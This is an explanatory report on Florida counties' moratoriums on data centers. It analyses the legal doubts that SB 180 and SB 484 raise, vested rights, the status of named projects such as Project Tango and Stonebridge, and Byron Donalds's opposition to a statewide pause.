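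The study is due by July 1, 2027. The Legislature's 2027 regular session should end around two months earlier, so lawmakers probably can't act on the findings until 2028 unless the researchers finish early or the governor calls a special session.

Pasco County's consultant must finish by May 31, a month before the state study is due, and Lake County's extended moratorium runs only through June. Counties may need to extend their moratoriums if they want to use the state's recommendations in their own rules.

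## Can a Florida county lawfully pause data centers?

A Florida county can probably pause data centers of 50 MW or more, but its power to pause smaller ones is less certain. Florida courts let local governments stop taking applications while they rewrite their land-use rules. The doubt comes from SB 180, the hurricane-recovery law that bars stricter local development rules until October 2027. SB 484 may lift that bar for the largest data centers, but its wording is unclear and no Florida court appears to have ruled on it.

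### The ordinary rule

The main Florida case arose after Coral Springs, a city northwest of Fort Lauderdale, stopped processing site plans for townhouses and apartments for nine months in the late 1990s. WCI Communities, a developer with land zoned for that kind of housing, sued, arguing that the city had violated its right to due process and temporarily taken its property without compensation. WCI lost at trial and on appeal.

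Judge Shahood's opinion in *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs* (2004) applies the "rational basis" test. A court asks whether the government could have had a legitimate purpose and whether it could rationally have believed that the measure would serve that purpose. If the answers are even debatable, the government wins, and it doesn't need an emergency. The court accepted that a city may want to preserve the status quo while it plans, since developers could otherwise build what the new rules would prevent.

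Coral Springs also had a good record to show the court. Its ordinance listed what the city would study, including drainage, water and wastewater, and during the moratorium the city changed its rules on setbacks, parking, building length and landscaping. Data center moratoriums that list what the county will study, like those in Pasco and Clay, fit this pattern well. Madison County's draft, posted by WWALS, cites the case. A county that did nothing all year would have a weaker defense, because it would struggle to connect the pause to any new rules.

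It is less clear whether a county can turn applications away before it has finished adopting a moratorium. In June 2002 Joslyn Wilson, an assistant attorney general, advised the mayor of Cape Coral that the city apparently could not suspend building permits while it was still enacting one. That opinion was informal, and two years later the *WCI* court approved Coral Springs's use of "zoning in progress", the practice of holding applications while a rule change is pending.

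Volusia County relied on a similar doctrine in November 2023, when its staff refused a plan for a fuel terminal near Ormond Beach while the county was preparing an industrial moratorium. The developer, Belvedere, sued. The county argued in its *Response to Motion for Temp Inj* (2024) that Belvedere had filed no application before the council acted, so the status quo was that the county was not processing one. Pasco could make the same argument for its retroactive date of May 27, since it had no active data center application when its hearings began.

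### Is one year the limit?

One year is not a fixed legal maximum for data center moratoriums. Pasco's attorney advised that a moratorium there can run for only a year at a time, but Leon County adopted one for 18 months. The Florida Legislature's *Ch. 2025-172* (2025), an affordable housing law, generally limits moratoriums on the multifamily projects it protects to 90 days in any three years. SB 484 has no such limit for data center moratoriums.

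A county is more likely to have to compensate landowners if its pause lasts more than a year. In a 2002 case about land around Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court refused to treat 32 months of moratoriums as an automatic taking of property. But it suggested that courts should view a moratorium of more than one year with "special skepticism".

Florida's Bert J. Harris Jr. Private Property Protection Act of 1995 creates a second risk. It lets owners seek compensation when a government "inordinately burdens" their property, even if the burden is not a constitutional taking. The act generally excludes temporary effects, but a restriction on development that lasts more than a year may count. Bay County Coastal published a discussion of the act during that county's debate over data centers.

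This probably explains why twelve months is so common. Sarasota's county attorney, Joshua Moye, called a 12-month freeze "the straightforward legal way to go", according to the Sarasota News Leader's *12-month freeze on any acceptance or approval of data center applications* (2026). The St. Johns moratorium lasts three days less than a year. Leon's will last 18 months, so the county may need to show that it used the time.

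Repeated extensions may not avoid the problem, because an owner who had waited three years could argue that three one-year moratoriums were a single three-year one. The Pasco residents who requested three to five years were therefore asking the county to take a much larger legal risk, even if commissioners voted on it a year at a time.

### What SB 180 forbids

SB 180, published as the Florida Legislature's *Ch. 2025-190* (2025), applies to counties listed in the federal disaster declarations for Hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton, and to the cities in them. That turned out to be every county in Florida, as Busch (2026) notes in *Local community planning has a double standard in Florida*. Until October 1, 2027, these governments may not "propose or adopt":

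- a moratorium on building or rebuilding on property that those hurricanes damaged
- "more restrictive or burdensome amendments to its comprehensive plan or land development regulations"
- "more restrictive or burdensome procedures" for reviewing or approving site plans and development permits

Any measure that breaks these rules is void from the start.

The first rule covers only moratoriums on land that the hurricanes damaged, and Palm Beach County exempted that land to avoid violating it. For one year after a new hurricane, another part of the same law bars counties near its track from adopting a moratorium on construction on "any property". Lawmakers presumably intended the difference. If the rules on regulations and procedures already covered every moratorium, lawmakers would have had no reason to limit the first rule to damaged property.

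A developer would answer that a county refusing to accept a site plan has made its procedure more burdensome. Palm Beach County's moratorium also amends its land development regulations, because commissioners wrote it into the county's zoning code. On this view, the narrow rule adds special protection for hurricane victims without letting counties stop everyone else.

The permanent rules that follow a moratorium are easier to challenge than the moratorium itself. Wider buffers, larger separations and mandatory sound studies are all "more restrictive", and the narrow wording about moratoriums doesn't help a county defend them. If SB 180 applies, Pasco could not adopt stricter rules until October 1, 2027, about eleven weeks after a one-year moratorium adopted on July 14, 2026 runs out. A developer could even challenge the moratorium by arguing that a pause cannot be rationally related to rules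 the county may not adopt. The county could reply that it needs the time to prepare rules for October 2027, but it would then have to extend the moratorium past a year or accept applications under its old code for about eleven weeks.

Residents and owners of businesses in the county can sue to enforce SB 180. Once they file a complaint that shows a violation, they are entitled to a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the moratorium while the case continues. If they win, the county pays their attorney fees. However, the county can avoid those fees if it announces within 14 days of a challenger's written notice that it intends to repeal the moratorium, and then repeals it within another 14 days. This makes it less risky for a county that is unsure of the law to adopt a moratorium now and wait for a challenge.

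The rule about new hurricanes has no end date. It applies to counties that are within 100 miles of a hurricane's track and are listed in a federal disaster declaration. A hurricane in 2027 could therefore stop some counties from adopting new moratoriums even after October, unless SB 484 protects them.

### Does SB 484 restore the power?

Under SB 484 as enacted, local governments keep the planning and land development regulation powers and responsibilities "granted by law with respect to large load customers".

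In their report, Palm Beach County's staff read this as an exception to SB 180. They point out that lawmakers adopted it after SB 180 and that it does not limit the county's authority over large load customers, so they conclude that neither the moratorium nor the rules that follow it would conflict with SB 180. The newer law is also more specific than SB 180, which covers development in general. When two statutes conflict, courts usually prefer the later one and the more specific one.

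The section's stated purpose also supports the counties' case. Lawmakers wrote that the planning problems of data centers and other large users "shall be addressed through local comprehensive planning and land development regulations". Many counties had no rules for data centers when DeSantis signed the law in May 2026, so they would almost certainly need to adopt some to address those problems. New rules would usually be stricter than having no rules.

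Developers have a good argument based on two phrases in the same sentence. To "maintain" authority is to keep what one already has, and by May 2026 SB 180 had suspended part of the counties' authority. The authority must also be "granted by law", and SB 180 is part of the law. SB 484 doesn't mention SB 180, and it has no clause making it apply despite other statutes. Courts are reluctant to find that one law has implicitly repealed part of another if both can operate together. Here they could, because counties could still enforce their old rules against data centers.

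Developers can also argue that the Legislature had a direct way to restore local authority in 2026 and didn't use it. The Senate passed a separate bill, SB 840, to scale back SB 180, but the House never took it up. However, SB 840 concerned all development, so House members could have opposed it and still wanted an exception for data centers.

The counties' reading seems somewhat better. If SB 484 restored nothing, the section would give counties no new power to deal with large data centers until October 2027, which is hard to reconcile with its stated purpose and with lawmakers' decision to put it into effect immediately. The main weakness of this reading is that SB 484 also created state rules on electricity and water, and lawmakers may have included the sentence only to make clear that those rules don't replace local zoning.

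When DeSantis signed the bill, Pinellas County leaders were waiting for legal opinions on whether it overrode SB 180, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers*. Nassau County invited a law firm that specializes in local government to present on how the two laws interact, according to an email published by Putnam County. Busch, of 1000 Friends of Florida, wrote that the state's statutes would now say "two opposite things about local comprehensive planning".

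### Data centers below 50 MW

SB 484 protects local authority only over large load customers, so it doesn't help counties such as Pasco and Clay defend their pauses on smaller data centers. For a project like David Miltenberger's 19.9 MW data center, Pasco would have to defend its moratorium under SB 180 alone.

The county's best argument is probably that SB 180's moratorium rule covers only hurricane-damaged property. It could also argue that the moratorium isn't "more restrictive" than its existing code, because Engel, the planning director, reads that code as already excluding data centers. But Axios reported that Pasco's administrator told commissioners the code didn't really regulate data centers, and a developer would quote that in court. The moratorium also blocks rezoning requests, which the existing code allowed.

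A third argument is weak. It relies on SB 484's findings, where the phrase "data centers and other large load customers" might seem to include data centers of any size, but the sentence that protects local authority mentions only large load customers.

Some local governments avoided this problem by copying the state's 50 MW threshold. Lakeland's city attorney, Palmer Davis, said the city's proposed moratorium would cover large data centers and other "large load customers" as SB 484 defines them, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Lakeland begins drafting one-year moratorium for large-scale data centers*. Palm Beach and Sarasota counties also chose 50 MW, which gives them a stronger legal position than Pasco.

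Walton County took more legal risk than Pasco by banning data centers permanently. Its ordinance calls the prohibited uses "contrary and repugnant" to the county's interests. The *WCI* court's reasoning about preserving the status quo doesn't fit a ban with no end date, although the lenient rational basis test would still apply. A permanent ban is also clearly a more restrictive land development regulation. Walton can rely on SB 484 for data centers above 50 MW, but for smaller ones it has neither that protection nor the argument about SB 180's narrow moratorium rule.

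### Hillsborough waits, and Pinellas relies on its old code

Hillsborough County, which contains Tampa, received more cautious legal advice than its neighbors. Commissioner Donna Cameron Cepeda wanted a five-year moratorium, but the county attorney's office said SB 180 would not allow one, according to Alspach (2026), in *Hillsborough County to draft large-scale data center ban*. Cepeda instead asked for an ordinance that would be ready when the law expires. When a reporter asked how SB 180 prevented a moratorium in Hillsborough but not in other counties, a county spokesperson referred the question to the Legislature.

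The draft would take effect after October 1, 2027, or sooner if the courts strike down SB 180, as Llovio (2026) reported in *Hillsborough latest locality to take up ban on data centers*. But SB 180 forbids counties to "propose or adopt" the measures it covers before October 2027, so delaying the start date may not help if commissioners vote on the ordinance before then. Waiting until October 2027 to vote would be safer.

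Waiting may do Hillsborough little harm. The county had no formal applications in August, and its development services director said the code does not list data centers as a use, so commissioners would have to add them before anyone could build one on unincorporated land. But landowners were already marketing 1,000 acres east of Tampa, which they call University Energy Park, as a possible data center site. If they applied and challenged the county's reading of its code, Hillsborough would have no moratorium to rely on.

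Pinellas County, across Tampa Bay, decided to rely on its existing code. Commissioner Kathleen Peters wanted a ban in the spring, but SB 180 seemed to rule it out, according to Styza's *Peters seeks to block data centers despite state law*. A company had already asked about a site along Gandy Boulevard. Commissioners later agreed to have staff prepare a resolution stating that the existing code does not allow large-scale AI data centers, according to Business Observer's *Pinellas County closes the door on large-scale data centers*. Cities in Pinellas can still consider proposals on their own land.

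This avoids SB 180 because a county that restates its existing rules has not amended them. Escambia's commissioners did much the same in July. But a resolution cannot change what is in the code. Tidings' *Pinellas residents want data centers blocked* argues that commissioners will probably have to put any stronger protections in writing. A developer could claim that a data center fits an existing category, as Miltenberger did in Pasco, and Florida courts generally read unclear zoning terms in the landowner's favor.

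The approach works better when officials can explain why no category fits, as Alachua County has done for large data centers. Those reasons would be less convincing for a 3 MW data center in an ordinary office building.

### The lawsuits against SB 180

In May 2025, before SB 180 became law, Flagler County's deputy county attorney, Moylan (2025), warned in *2025 SB 180* that the bill could undermine local authority more than any earlier state preemption. Flagler's commissioners still adopted a data center moratorium in August 2026.

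More than two dozen local governments are asking a court in Tallahassee to strike down SB 180. Their complaint, Weiss Serota Helfman Cole & Bierman's *SB 180 Complaint For Declaratory Relief* (2025), argues that the law has a defective title, classifies counties in a way unrelated to its purpose, intrudes on local self-government and forces local governments to spend money the state has not provided. 1000 Friends of Florida and an Orange County resident, Rachel Hildebrand, filed a second suit in October 2025, and the court joined the two cases.

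In February 2026 the judge dismissed some claims but let two of Hildebrand's continue, along with the local governments' claim about unfunded costs, according to 1000 Friends of Florida. Florida's constitution generally frees counties and cities from laws that make them spend money unless lawmakers find that the law serves an important state interest and meet a further condition, such as passing it with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 180* lists votes of 34–1 and 106–0, which meet that condition, so the local governments may have to focus on whether lawmakers made the required finding.

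Some of these governments have acted before a ruling. Orange County joined the challenge in 2025 and adopted its data center moratorium on December 1, 2026. Manatee County, which also joined, told staff in late July to draft one, Llovio reported. A victory would remove most of the doubt about data centers below 50 MW and could let Hillsborough's moratorium start early. But the main restrictions end in October 2027, so a slow case may not help the counties much.

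Senator Nick DiCeglie, who had sponsored SB 180, filed SB 840 to end the statewide restrictions sooner, in mid-2026. The bill would also have limited future restrictions to rebuilding after hurricanes and shrunk the affected area from 100 miles around a storm's track to 50. The Senate passed it 38–0, but it did not become law. If it had, most of the counties that adopted moratoriums in the summer and fall of 2026 would have had little reason to worry about SB 180.

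### Lawsuits over moratoriums

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have sued a Florida county or city over a data center moratorium, perhaps partly because few had pending applications. A developer may also prefer to wait a year rather than sue the commissioners who will later vote on its project.

Builders and state officials have used SB 180 against other local rules. After Deltona, a city north of Orlando, approved a nine-month moratorium on housing in June 2025, developers sent the city a formal pre-suit notice, according to 1000 Friends of Florida's *Local Impacts of SB 180*. The state Department of Commerce has declared some counties' plan amendments void. The department may be less eager to act against data center moratoriums, because its secretary, Alex Kelly, has criticized the Fort Meade data center and defended residents' right to public input on it. But SB 180 lets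 residents and business owners sue without the state's help.

Texas has the clearest example of a successful challenge. In May 2026 the commissioners of rural Hill County, in the north of the state, voted 3–2 to pause data center construction for up to a year. RCM Hill, a company with contracts to buy more than 800 acres there, sued for $100 million in federal court. The county repealed the moratorium about a week later and adopted a checklist for developers instead, according to Goldenstein of The Texas Tribune. County Judge Shane Brassell, the county's top elected official, still called the pause a success because some less desirable projects had left.

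The repeal has little bearing on Florida's counties because Texas counties have much weaker powers. Texas counties typically have no general power to zone land or block development. According to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), the company argued that counties may act only where state law authorizes them, and that no law authorized a moratorium. Florida's counties have broad powers of self-government, and the state requires them to plan and regulate land use. A Florida developer would instead have to show that SB 180 took away part of that power.

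The company's demand for compensation is more relevant because it relied partly on the US Constitution, which applies in both states. The company claimed that the moratorium had destroyed the value of its purchase rights. But Hill County gave in before any judge ruled on that claim, and the Lake Tahoe and Coral Springs decisions suggest that a claim over a one-year pause would be hard to win. A small county might still settle or repeal its moratorium because it can't afford to defend a $100 million lawsuit.

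Hill County's checklist makes developers disclose a project's effects on infrastructure, traffic and resources before they can proceed. This approach could also be harder to copy in Florida, because a new checklist for a 20 MW data center could itself be a "more restrictive or burdensome" procedure under SB 180.

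## Which projects can go ahead despite a moratorium?

Most of Florida's best-known data center proposals fall outside the local moratoriums. Some are on land where zoning already allows data centers, some have applications that predate the cut-off, and others are inside cities that a county's ordinance does not cover.

A project may go unbuilt even if no moratorium blocks it. Of the six proposals that have drawn the most attention, developers withdrew two, in Citrus and St. Lucie counties, although no moratorium applied to either. Palm Beach County's commissioners rejected the expansion of a third, Project Tango, even though it was exempt from the county's moratorium.

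### When zoning or an early application protects a project

If the zoning already lists data centers as a permitted use, the owner doesn't need a rezoning but usually still needs site plan approval and building permits, which a moratorium can also freeze. The project is therefore protected only if the moratorium exempts it or the owner has a vested right, a legally protected claim to finish the project under the earlier rules.

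The Florida Supreme Court set out the usual test for vested rights in *Hollywood Beach Hotel Co. v. City of Hollywood* (1976). The owner must have relied in good faith on something the government did or failed to do, and must have changed position so much, or taken on such large expenses, that taking the right away would be "highly inequitable and unjust."

Suppose a city approves the site plan for a 60 MW data center, and the developer pours the foundations and orders $40 million of transformers before the city adopts a moratorium. The developer then has a strong claim to go ahead with the project. The claim would be weak if the developer had only bought land because the zoning looked favorable, since Florida courts generally don't treat zoning as a promise that the rules will stay the same. Spending money after learning a moratorium is coming also makes it harder to show good faith.

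An application gives an owner less protection than an approval does. In *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980), a Florida appeals court held that a city could refuse a building permit if a zoning change that would prohibit the project was already pending when the owner applied. An owner who applied earlier has a better claim to a decision under the old rules, so the exact cut-off date matters.

Even then, the owner has a claim to a decision but may still lose. A developer asking for new zoning is especially likely to lose, since the existing rules don't allow the project. A county that exempts pending rezoning requests may be giving developers more than the law requires.

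### Auburndale: zoning from 2023

Auburndale annexed the site of its proposed data center in 2023 and approved it that December for industrial development under rules that permit a data center, Commander reported. Construction of two warehouses on the 75-acre site began in early 2024. Pace Road DC Development bought the property in December 2025 and filed plans in November 2026 to convert the warehouses into a 350 MW data center that could grow to 700 MW.

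The city is considering a one-year moratorium that would exempt this project because existing zoning allows it. By early December, there appeared to be no reported final vote on the moratorium and no decision on the conversion plans.

The city may not have to exempt the project. Pace Road can point to the 2023 approval and the price it paid for the property. But someone else started the buildings as warehouses nearly two years before Pace Road bought them. A court would consider how much the company has spent on the data center itself, and whether it spent the money before it knew the city might object.

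Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Commander that it may be difficult to stop the project now and that the owners might sue if officials tried. Jewett also thought the remaining permits might offer a way to stop it. That would be hard if the plans comply with the city's code, since a city generally can't refuse a building permit just because a project is unpopular. Opponents have also appealed to Donalds, who doesn't take office until January.

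### DeSoto County: an exemption for pending rezonings

In DeSoto County, DCIP Group wants to build more than a dozen data centers on 1,300 acres, powered by natural gas instead of the electric grid. The county initially sped up its reviews and interpreted its rules in ways that allowed the project to advance, according to Herman (2026), in *DeSoto County fast-tracked data center project, now commissioners may hit pause*. In March, the county rezoned 34 acres at a closed power plant, where DCIP plans its first building. The company then applied to rezone more than 800 additional acres.

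The county's Planning Commission recommended on July 7 that a moratorium cover those applications and last two years. But the county's attorney advised commissioners to exclude the applications and limit the pause to one year, and they followed that advice on July 28, Suncoast Searchlight reported. All four voting commissioners supported the measure, and the fifth recused himself.

The exemption covers rezoning applications, but DCIP would still need other approvals before building. If the moratorium freezes those, the company could win its rezonings and still have to wait until July 2027. By the company's figures, more than 400 of the 1,300 acres were neither rezoned nor part of the pending applications, so new requests for that land would probably have to wait too.

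Commissioners can also reject the rezonings. They have good reason to ask for more detail first, since DCIP's chief executive, Jon Brown, said the project might use from zero to 3 million gallons of water a day. No decision on the 800 acres appears to have been reported by early December.

### Citrus County: exempt, then withdrawn

The Deltona Corporation, a land developer, wanted to add 798.6 acres to the 557.4-acre Holder Industrial Park in Citrus County, according to WWALS's *Citrus County Datacenter Moratorium, but application already in progress* (2026). The company needed the county to change the land from residential to heavy industrial in both the comprehensive plan and the zoning code, and had not announced a tenant.

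The moratorium that commissioners adopted on May 26 did not affect Deltona's proposal, the most controversial in the county. County attorneys said it would not apply because Deltona had filed before commissioners began discussing a moratorium, Tampa Bay 28 reported.

Deltona's revised maps showed a data center area of up to 777 acres. Joe Hicks, a local resident and data center infrastructure expert who formally intervened in the case, argued that an area that size could support 1,800 to 2,700 MW. He also said the revised application had dropped some earlier water protections. In June, more than 200 people attended a nearly nine-hour planning board hearing, and the board unanimously recommended denial, according to 352Today (2026).

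The county commissioners then refused to postpone their own hearing from July 14 to November. On June 23 Deltona withdrew both applications, probably because it expected to lose.

Deltona also lost its exemption when it withdrew, so the moratorium, which did not stop the Holder project, now makes it harder to revive. If Deltona files again before the moratorium expires in late May 2027, the new application will be too late to qualify for the exemption. If it waits, it will probably face the stricter rules that the county is writing.

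### Project Tango: rejected in July, approved in October

Project Tango, on 202 acres in western Palm Beach County, has the most complicated history of the six. A 2016 approval lets its owner, PBA Holdings, build a 206,000-square-foot data center and 1.2 million square feet of warehouses (Brutus, 2026, *Palm Beach County rejects controversial Project Tango AI data center*). In January 2025, commissioners approved a larger master plan of about 2 million square feet, mostly described as warehouses (Palm Beach County, *Project Tango*).

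PBA applied in October 2025 to expand again. After revisions, it was asking for 3.6 million square feet, including about 1 million for an AI data center. Brutus put the project's expected power draw at 600 MW, three times the figure in the regional planning council's inventory.

Shortly before the July hearing, Palm Beach County commissioners voted 5–2 to freeze new data center applications while the county wrote new rules, according to Commercial Observer's *Palm Beach County Pauses Data Center Applications*. PBA had already applied, so its request still went to a hearing. On July 15, after about 12 hours, commissioners denied it 5–1, with one member recused. Vice Mayor Marci Woodward said the project was not compatible with the comprehensive plan and needed too many special conditions.

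The denial did not affect the earlier approvals, and construction on the site continued, according to the West Palm Beach television station WPTV. PBA could reapply for the full expansion without waiting a year, but it would have to follow the county's new rules.

PBA had another application pending, which needed approval only from county staff. It would keep the total at about 2 million square feet but increase the space for data processing from 200,000 to 698,000 square feet. Staff asked for studies of noise, vibration and heat. On September 28, PBA's lawyer, Ethan Loeb, replied that these requests went beyond the zoning code and exposed the county to "potentially catastrophic financial liability", Engelhardt (2026) reports in *Project Tango lawyer threatened county*. Loeb also threatened to hold the zoning director, Wendy Hernandez, personally liable.

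Hernandez approved the application on October 7, less than two weeks after commissioners adopted the moratorium. She attached many conditions, some of which PBA would not accept. The timing doesn't prove that the threat changed her decision, since staff may have concluded that the request fit the master plan commissioners had already approved.

PBA's vested rights claim looks stronger than Pace Road's in Auburndale, because the county had approved data center buildings on PBA's site and construction had begun. The main dispute is over what kind of data center the county approved. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, argues that the 2016 approval covered a "server farm" and not an AI data center. The county's Zoning Commission made a similar distinction in July, treating ordinary data centers as light industry and a hyperscale AI campus as closer to heavy industry. If a court accepted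 this distinction, PBA might have a vested right to a conventional data center but not to an AI campus.

The October approval may not be final. *Palm Beach County rethinks data center rules* (Brutus, 2026) reported in late October that the county would have the final say on the project. Engelhardt wrote on November 21 that a new public hearing was near.

The moratorium may still affect another part of the site. The site's co-owner, WPB Logistics Owner, asked county staff how it could replace the 1.2 million square feet of warehouse with four data center buildings. The county's project page listed this as a request for advice before a formal application. The moratorium would block the buildings if they would need 50 MW or more and the company had not filed a complete application by the cut-off.

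### Fort Meade and other places a county can't reach

A moratorium in Polk County would not stop the proposed data centers in Auburndale or Fort Meade, because both cities control their own land use. On April 14, Fort Meade's commissioners approved a development agreement for Stonebridge, a $2.6 billion project. They had delayed an earlier vote after an attorney's advice led them to start a longer approval process, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Procedural hiccup delays vote on controversial Polk County data center proposal*.

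The agreement may protect the developer from a later city moratorium. Under Florida's law on development agreements, the local rules in force when the parties sign generally govern the project until the agreement expires. A city can apply newer rules in some cases, such as when they are essential to public health or safety, but it must hold a hearing first.

State and regional permits are a bigger obstacle. The city made its approval conditional on a water permit from the Southwest Florida Water Management District. The day after the vote, Commerce Secretary Kelly wrote to the mayor that the project was "far from 'approved'" and "fundamentally flawed in its public facility planning".

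Kelly's letter, published by FloridaCommerce, listed several things the project still needed:

- a state environmental permit, and permits for air quality, water quality and stormwater
- a plan to protect wildlife
- approval from the railroad company CSX for a crossing that may not fit on the site
- a more complete plan for the extra traffic

The letter did not cancel the city's approval. Kelly's department does not issue the water permit, but Kelly sent copies of the letter to the agencies that decide on water and environmental permits. No decision on the water permit appears to have been reported by early December.

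The same limit on county power applies in Flagler County, where the moratorium covers only unincorporated land and so does not apply to a data center that DC Blox is building in the city of Palm Coast. City planners had approved one building of 35,000 square feet. In June an executive revealed plans for two buildings totaling 100,000 square feet, according to FlaglerLive's *Town Center Data Center Will Be 100,000 Square Feet* (2026). The larger plan should have gone through public hearings, and any later phases will need closer review by the city.

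Martin County, north of Palm Beach County, adopted a one-year moratorium by a 4–0 vote on October 27, according to *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development* (Sutton, 2026). At least 18 Florida counties now have a moratorium or ban. Martin County's moratorium does not apply in Indiantown, a village in the county with its own government. Indiantown's council considered a pause but decided to get more legal advice before acting, after an attorney for a proposed data center called Silver Fox 606 threatened to sue, WPTV reported. Silver Fox had earlier withdrawn its site plan application after residents opposed it.

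### St. Lucie County: withdrawn, but not necessarily finished

Sources disagree on whether St. Lucie County's largest proposal is still active. Sentinel Grove Technology Park, also called Project Jarvis, would have put up to 15 million square feet of buildings on about 1,200 acres of former citrus groves outside Fort Pierce. The developer withdrew its land-use application on February 26, 2026, according to both the opposition site's page *Why St. Lucie County is Very High risk* (2026) and the industry directory Data Center Map, which lists the project as canceled. But Busch described it as "under consideration" on May 1, 2026.

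The application almost certainly won't go forward, but the developer could file a new one. Commissioner Cathy Townsend said the developer was waiting to see what the Legislature did before officially dropping the project, according to WPTV's *Developer of St. Lucie County data center project may withdraw plan*. As of April, the same investment company still owned the land, which was still zoned for agriculture.

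Townsend said the developer withdrew because it expected new state restrictions. The county's planning board had also voted 4–2 against the change to the comprehensive plan that the project needed. No local moratorium contributed to the withdrawal, which came three months before Citrus County adopted what appears to be the state's first.

Other nearby projects may cause some confusion. Atlas Compute has been planning a data center, starting at 240 MW, at an industrial park in Fort Pierce. Hatfield (2026) reports in *New data center proposed for western St. Lucie County near Interstate 95* that someone applied to the city at the end of August to rezone a separate 203-acre site near Interstate 95 for a data center.

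### How often does a moratorium stop a named project?

Lakeland and North Port have taken a stricter approach to pending applications. Lakeland's commissioners voted 4–3 on August 3 to stop accepting or reviewing applications for data centers of 50 MW or more. LkldNow (2026) reports that the moratorium grew out of opposition to Project Swan, a proposed 600,000-square-foot data center. WUSF's *Lakeland issues correction, clarification on proposed data center status* (2026) explains that the project was still under review in June, when its developer withdrew from one review meeting but not from the process. The project must wait unless the ordinance exempts it.

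North Port's draft moratorium would let staff keep reviewing a pending data center application but bar final approval for 18 months, according to Sarasota Magazine. The developer could fix problems with its plans in the meantime, and the city could apply its new rules before deciding.

The table compares these projects with the six main cases and with Double Branch in Pasco County.

| Project | Size | Stage reached | Effect of moratorium | Latest known status |
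|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auburndale | 350 to 700 MW | Zoned in 2023; plans filed in November 2026 | Exempt under the city's proposal | No final decision |
| DCIP Group, DeSoto | 1,300 acres planned | 34 acres rezoned; more than 800 pending | Pending rezonings exempt | Rezonings can proceed |
| Holder, Citrus | 799 acres added to an existing park | Plan and zoning changes pending | Exempt | Withdrawn June 23 |
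| Stonebridge, Fort Meade | 4.4 million square feet | City approved agreement April 14 | A county pause would not apply | Needs a water permit |
| Project Tango, Palm Beach | 698,000 square feet of data center space | Large expansion denied; smaller one approved October 7 | Did not stop either decision | New hearing expected |
| Sentinel Grove, St. Lucie | Up to 15 million square feet | Planning board opposed it | None in force | Withdrawn February 26 |
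| Project Swan, Lakeland | 600,000 square feet | Under city review | Review stops | Apparently frozen |
| North Port | Several buildings | Under city review | Draft bars final approval | Under review in September |
| Double Branch, Pasco | 19.9 MW | No application filed | Blocked | On hold |

A moratorium has clearly stopped one of these nine projects, Double Branch, the smallest of those with a known power draw. A moratorium has probably also stopped Project Swan for a year, and North Port's draft moratorium would delay a third project. No moratorium has stopped any of the six main projects.

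Ordinary land-use decisions have done more than moratoriums to stop large projects. The Deltona project was withdrawn after a planning board recommended denial, and Palm Beach's commissioners voted down Tango's larger expansion. In April, Okeechobee County's commissioners dropped a proposed land-use category that would have opened farmland to data centers, ending the Okee-One project, according to WGCU's *Okee-One data center in Okeechobee scuttled by county officials* (2026).

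Moratoriums probably do more than these cases show, because developers who decide not to apply rarely make the news. A moratorium also keeps withdrawn projects from returning under the old rules and can stop exempt ones from expanding onto more land. But residents who want to stop a particular data center usually need to find out whether it already has zoning or a pending application. If it does, the hearing on that project may matter more than the vote on a moratorium.

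## Why did Byron Donalds oppose a statewide moratorium, and what did he propose instead?

Donalds opposed a statewide moratorium mainly because he believed Florida law already protected electric bills and water. Instead, he wanted developers to meet state and local conditions, and he introduced a bill in Congress to take data centers off the electric grid and public water systems. The Florida protections are weaker than he described. His bill has almost no chance of becoming law, and it would be harder on existing data centers than a moratorium on new ones would be.

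### What he said in June and July

Donalds had earlier said Florida should embrace data centers, citing its available land, according to The Capitolist. By June his campaign was stressing their costs, with an ad in which he told Floridians they would not have to pay for AI data centers if he became governor. He promised to fight for a ratepayer protection plan and said no data center would be built unless it protected Floridians' pocketbooks, Commander reported.

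At the Clearwater event on July 24, Donalds said he wanted to slow new data centers without stopping them statewide. He supported city and state efforts to regulate large data centers to protect water supplies and keep electric bills from rising further, WUSF reported. This position was compatible with local moratoriums like Pasco's.

Donalds was under pressure from both parties. On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul had ordered the country's first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, for up to a year, according to Scientific American. David Jolly, the leading Democrat in the race, wanted a halt in Florida. Paul Renner, one of Donalds's Republican rivals, called for a statewide moratorium on new AI data centers, according to the Renner campaign. Another Republican candidate, James Fishback, had made opposition to data centers central to his campaign.

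### His reasons

Donalds explained his position most fully in an August 3 radio interview, which Jacksonville Today's *Q&A* (2026) transcribed. He argued that state regulators control electric rates, that SB 484 stops data centers from raising them, that water permits protect the aquifer, and that the grid has room for only a few very large data centers anyway. He said candidates who promised moratoriums or bans "haven't sat down and done their homework".

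He contrasted Florida with Virginia, which he said was not a "regulated utility state" and had let data centers push up everyone else's bills. But Virginia also has a state commission that approves the rates of its largest utility, Dominion, and E3's study for Virginia's legislature found that data centers had not shifted costs to households in the past. Virginia is still more exposed than Florida to higher prices, because Dominion belongs to PJM, the regional grid where data center demand has helped drive up prices.

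Requiring a PSC vote also doesn't prevent rate increases. The interviewer pointed out that the commission had approved controversial increases, and that both the commission and the water districts had usually been friendly to applicants. Asked whether they would act to protect voters, Donalds answered "Absolutely" and recalled the algae blooms that had damaged southwest Florida's economy. The blooms explain why he cares about water, but not why the agencies would become stricter.

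Donalds made his strongest claim about SB 484 on July 22, when he wrote on X that it "ensures that utility rates will not go up due to data centers". Putterman rated this Half True. Mark McNees, a Florida State University professor who studies how AI data centers affect consumers, said the law "directs a process, not a result" and doesn't cap anyone's rates.

Fuel is one cost that SB 484 would not stop utilities from passing on to households. If extra demand from data centers raised a utility's average fuel cost by a tenth of a cent per kWh, the average Florida home would pay about $1.10 more a month. The law also leaves out city utilities and cooperatives, though Donalds's communications director, Gates McGavick, told Putterman that the campaign expected them "to follow suit".

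On water, Donalds said that data centers, like bottling companies and golf courses, must get a consumptive use permit from a water management district. That requirement predates SB 484, and it may not apply to a center that buys its water from a city. Donalds also said that new designs either use air cooling or recycle their water in a closed loop. Developers have promised such designs in Auburndale and Fort Meade, but state law doesn't require them.

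Donalds also argued that Florida's grid has 5,000 MW of spare power that no one has claimed, so the state could fit at most five data centers of 1,000 MW each. "That's what the law does," he said. But SB 484 sets no statewide limit. It allows for utilities to build new power plants for large customers and requires the PSC to make those customers pay for them.

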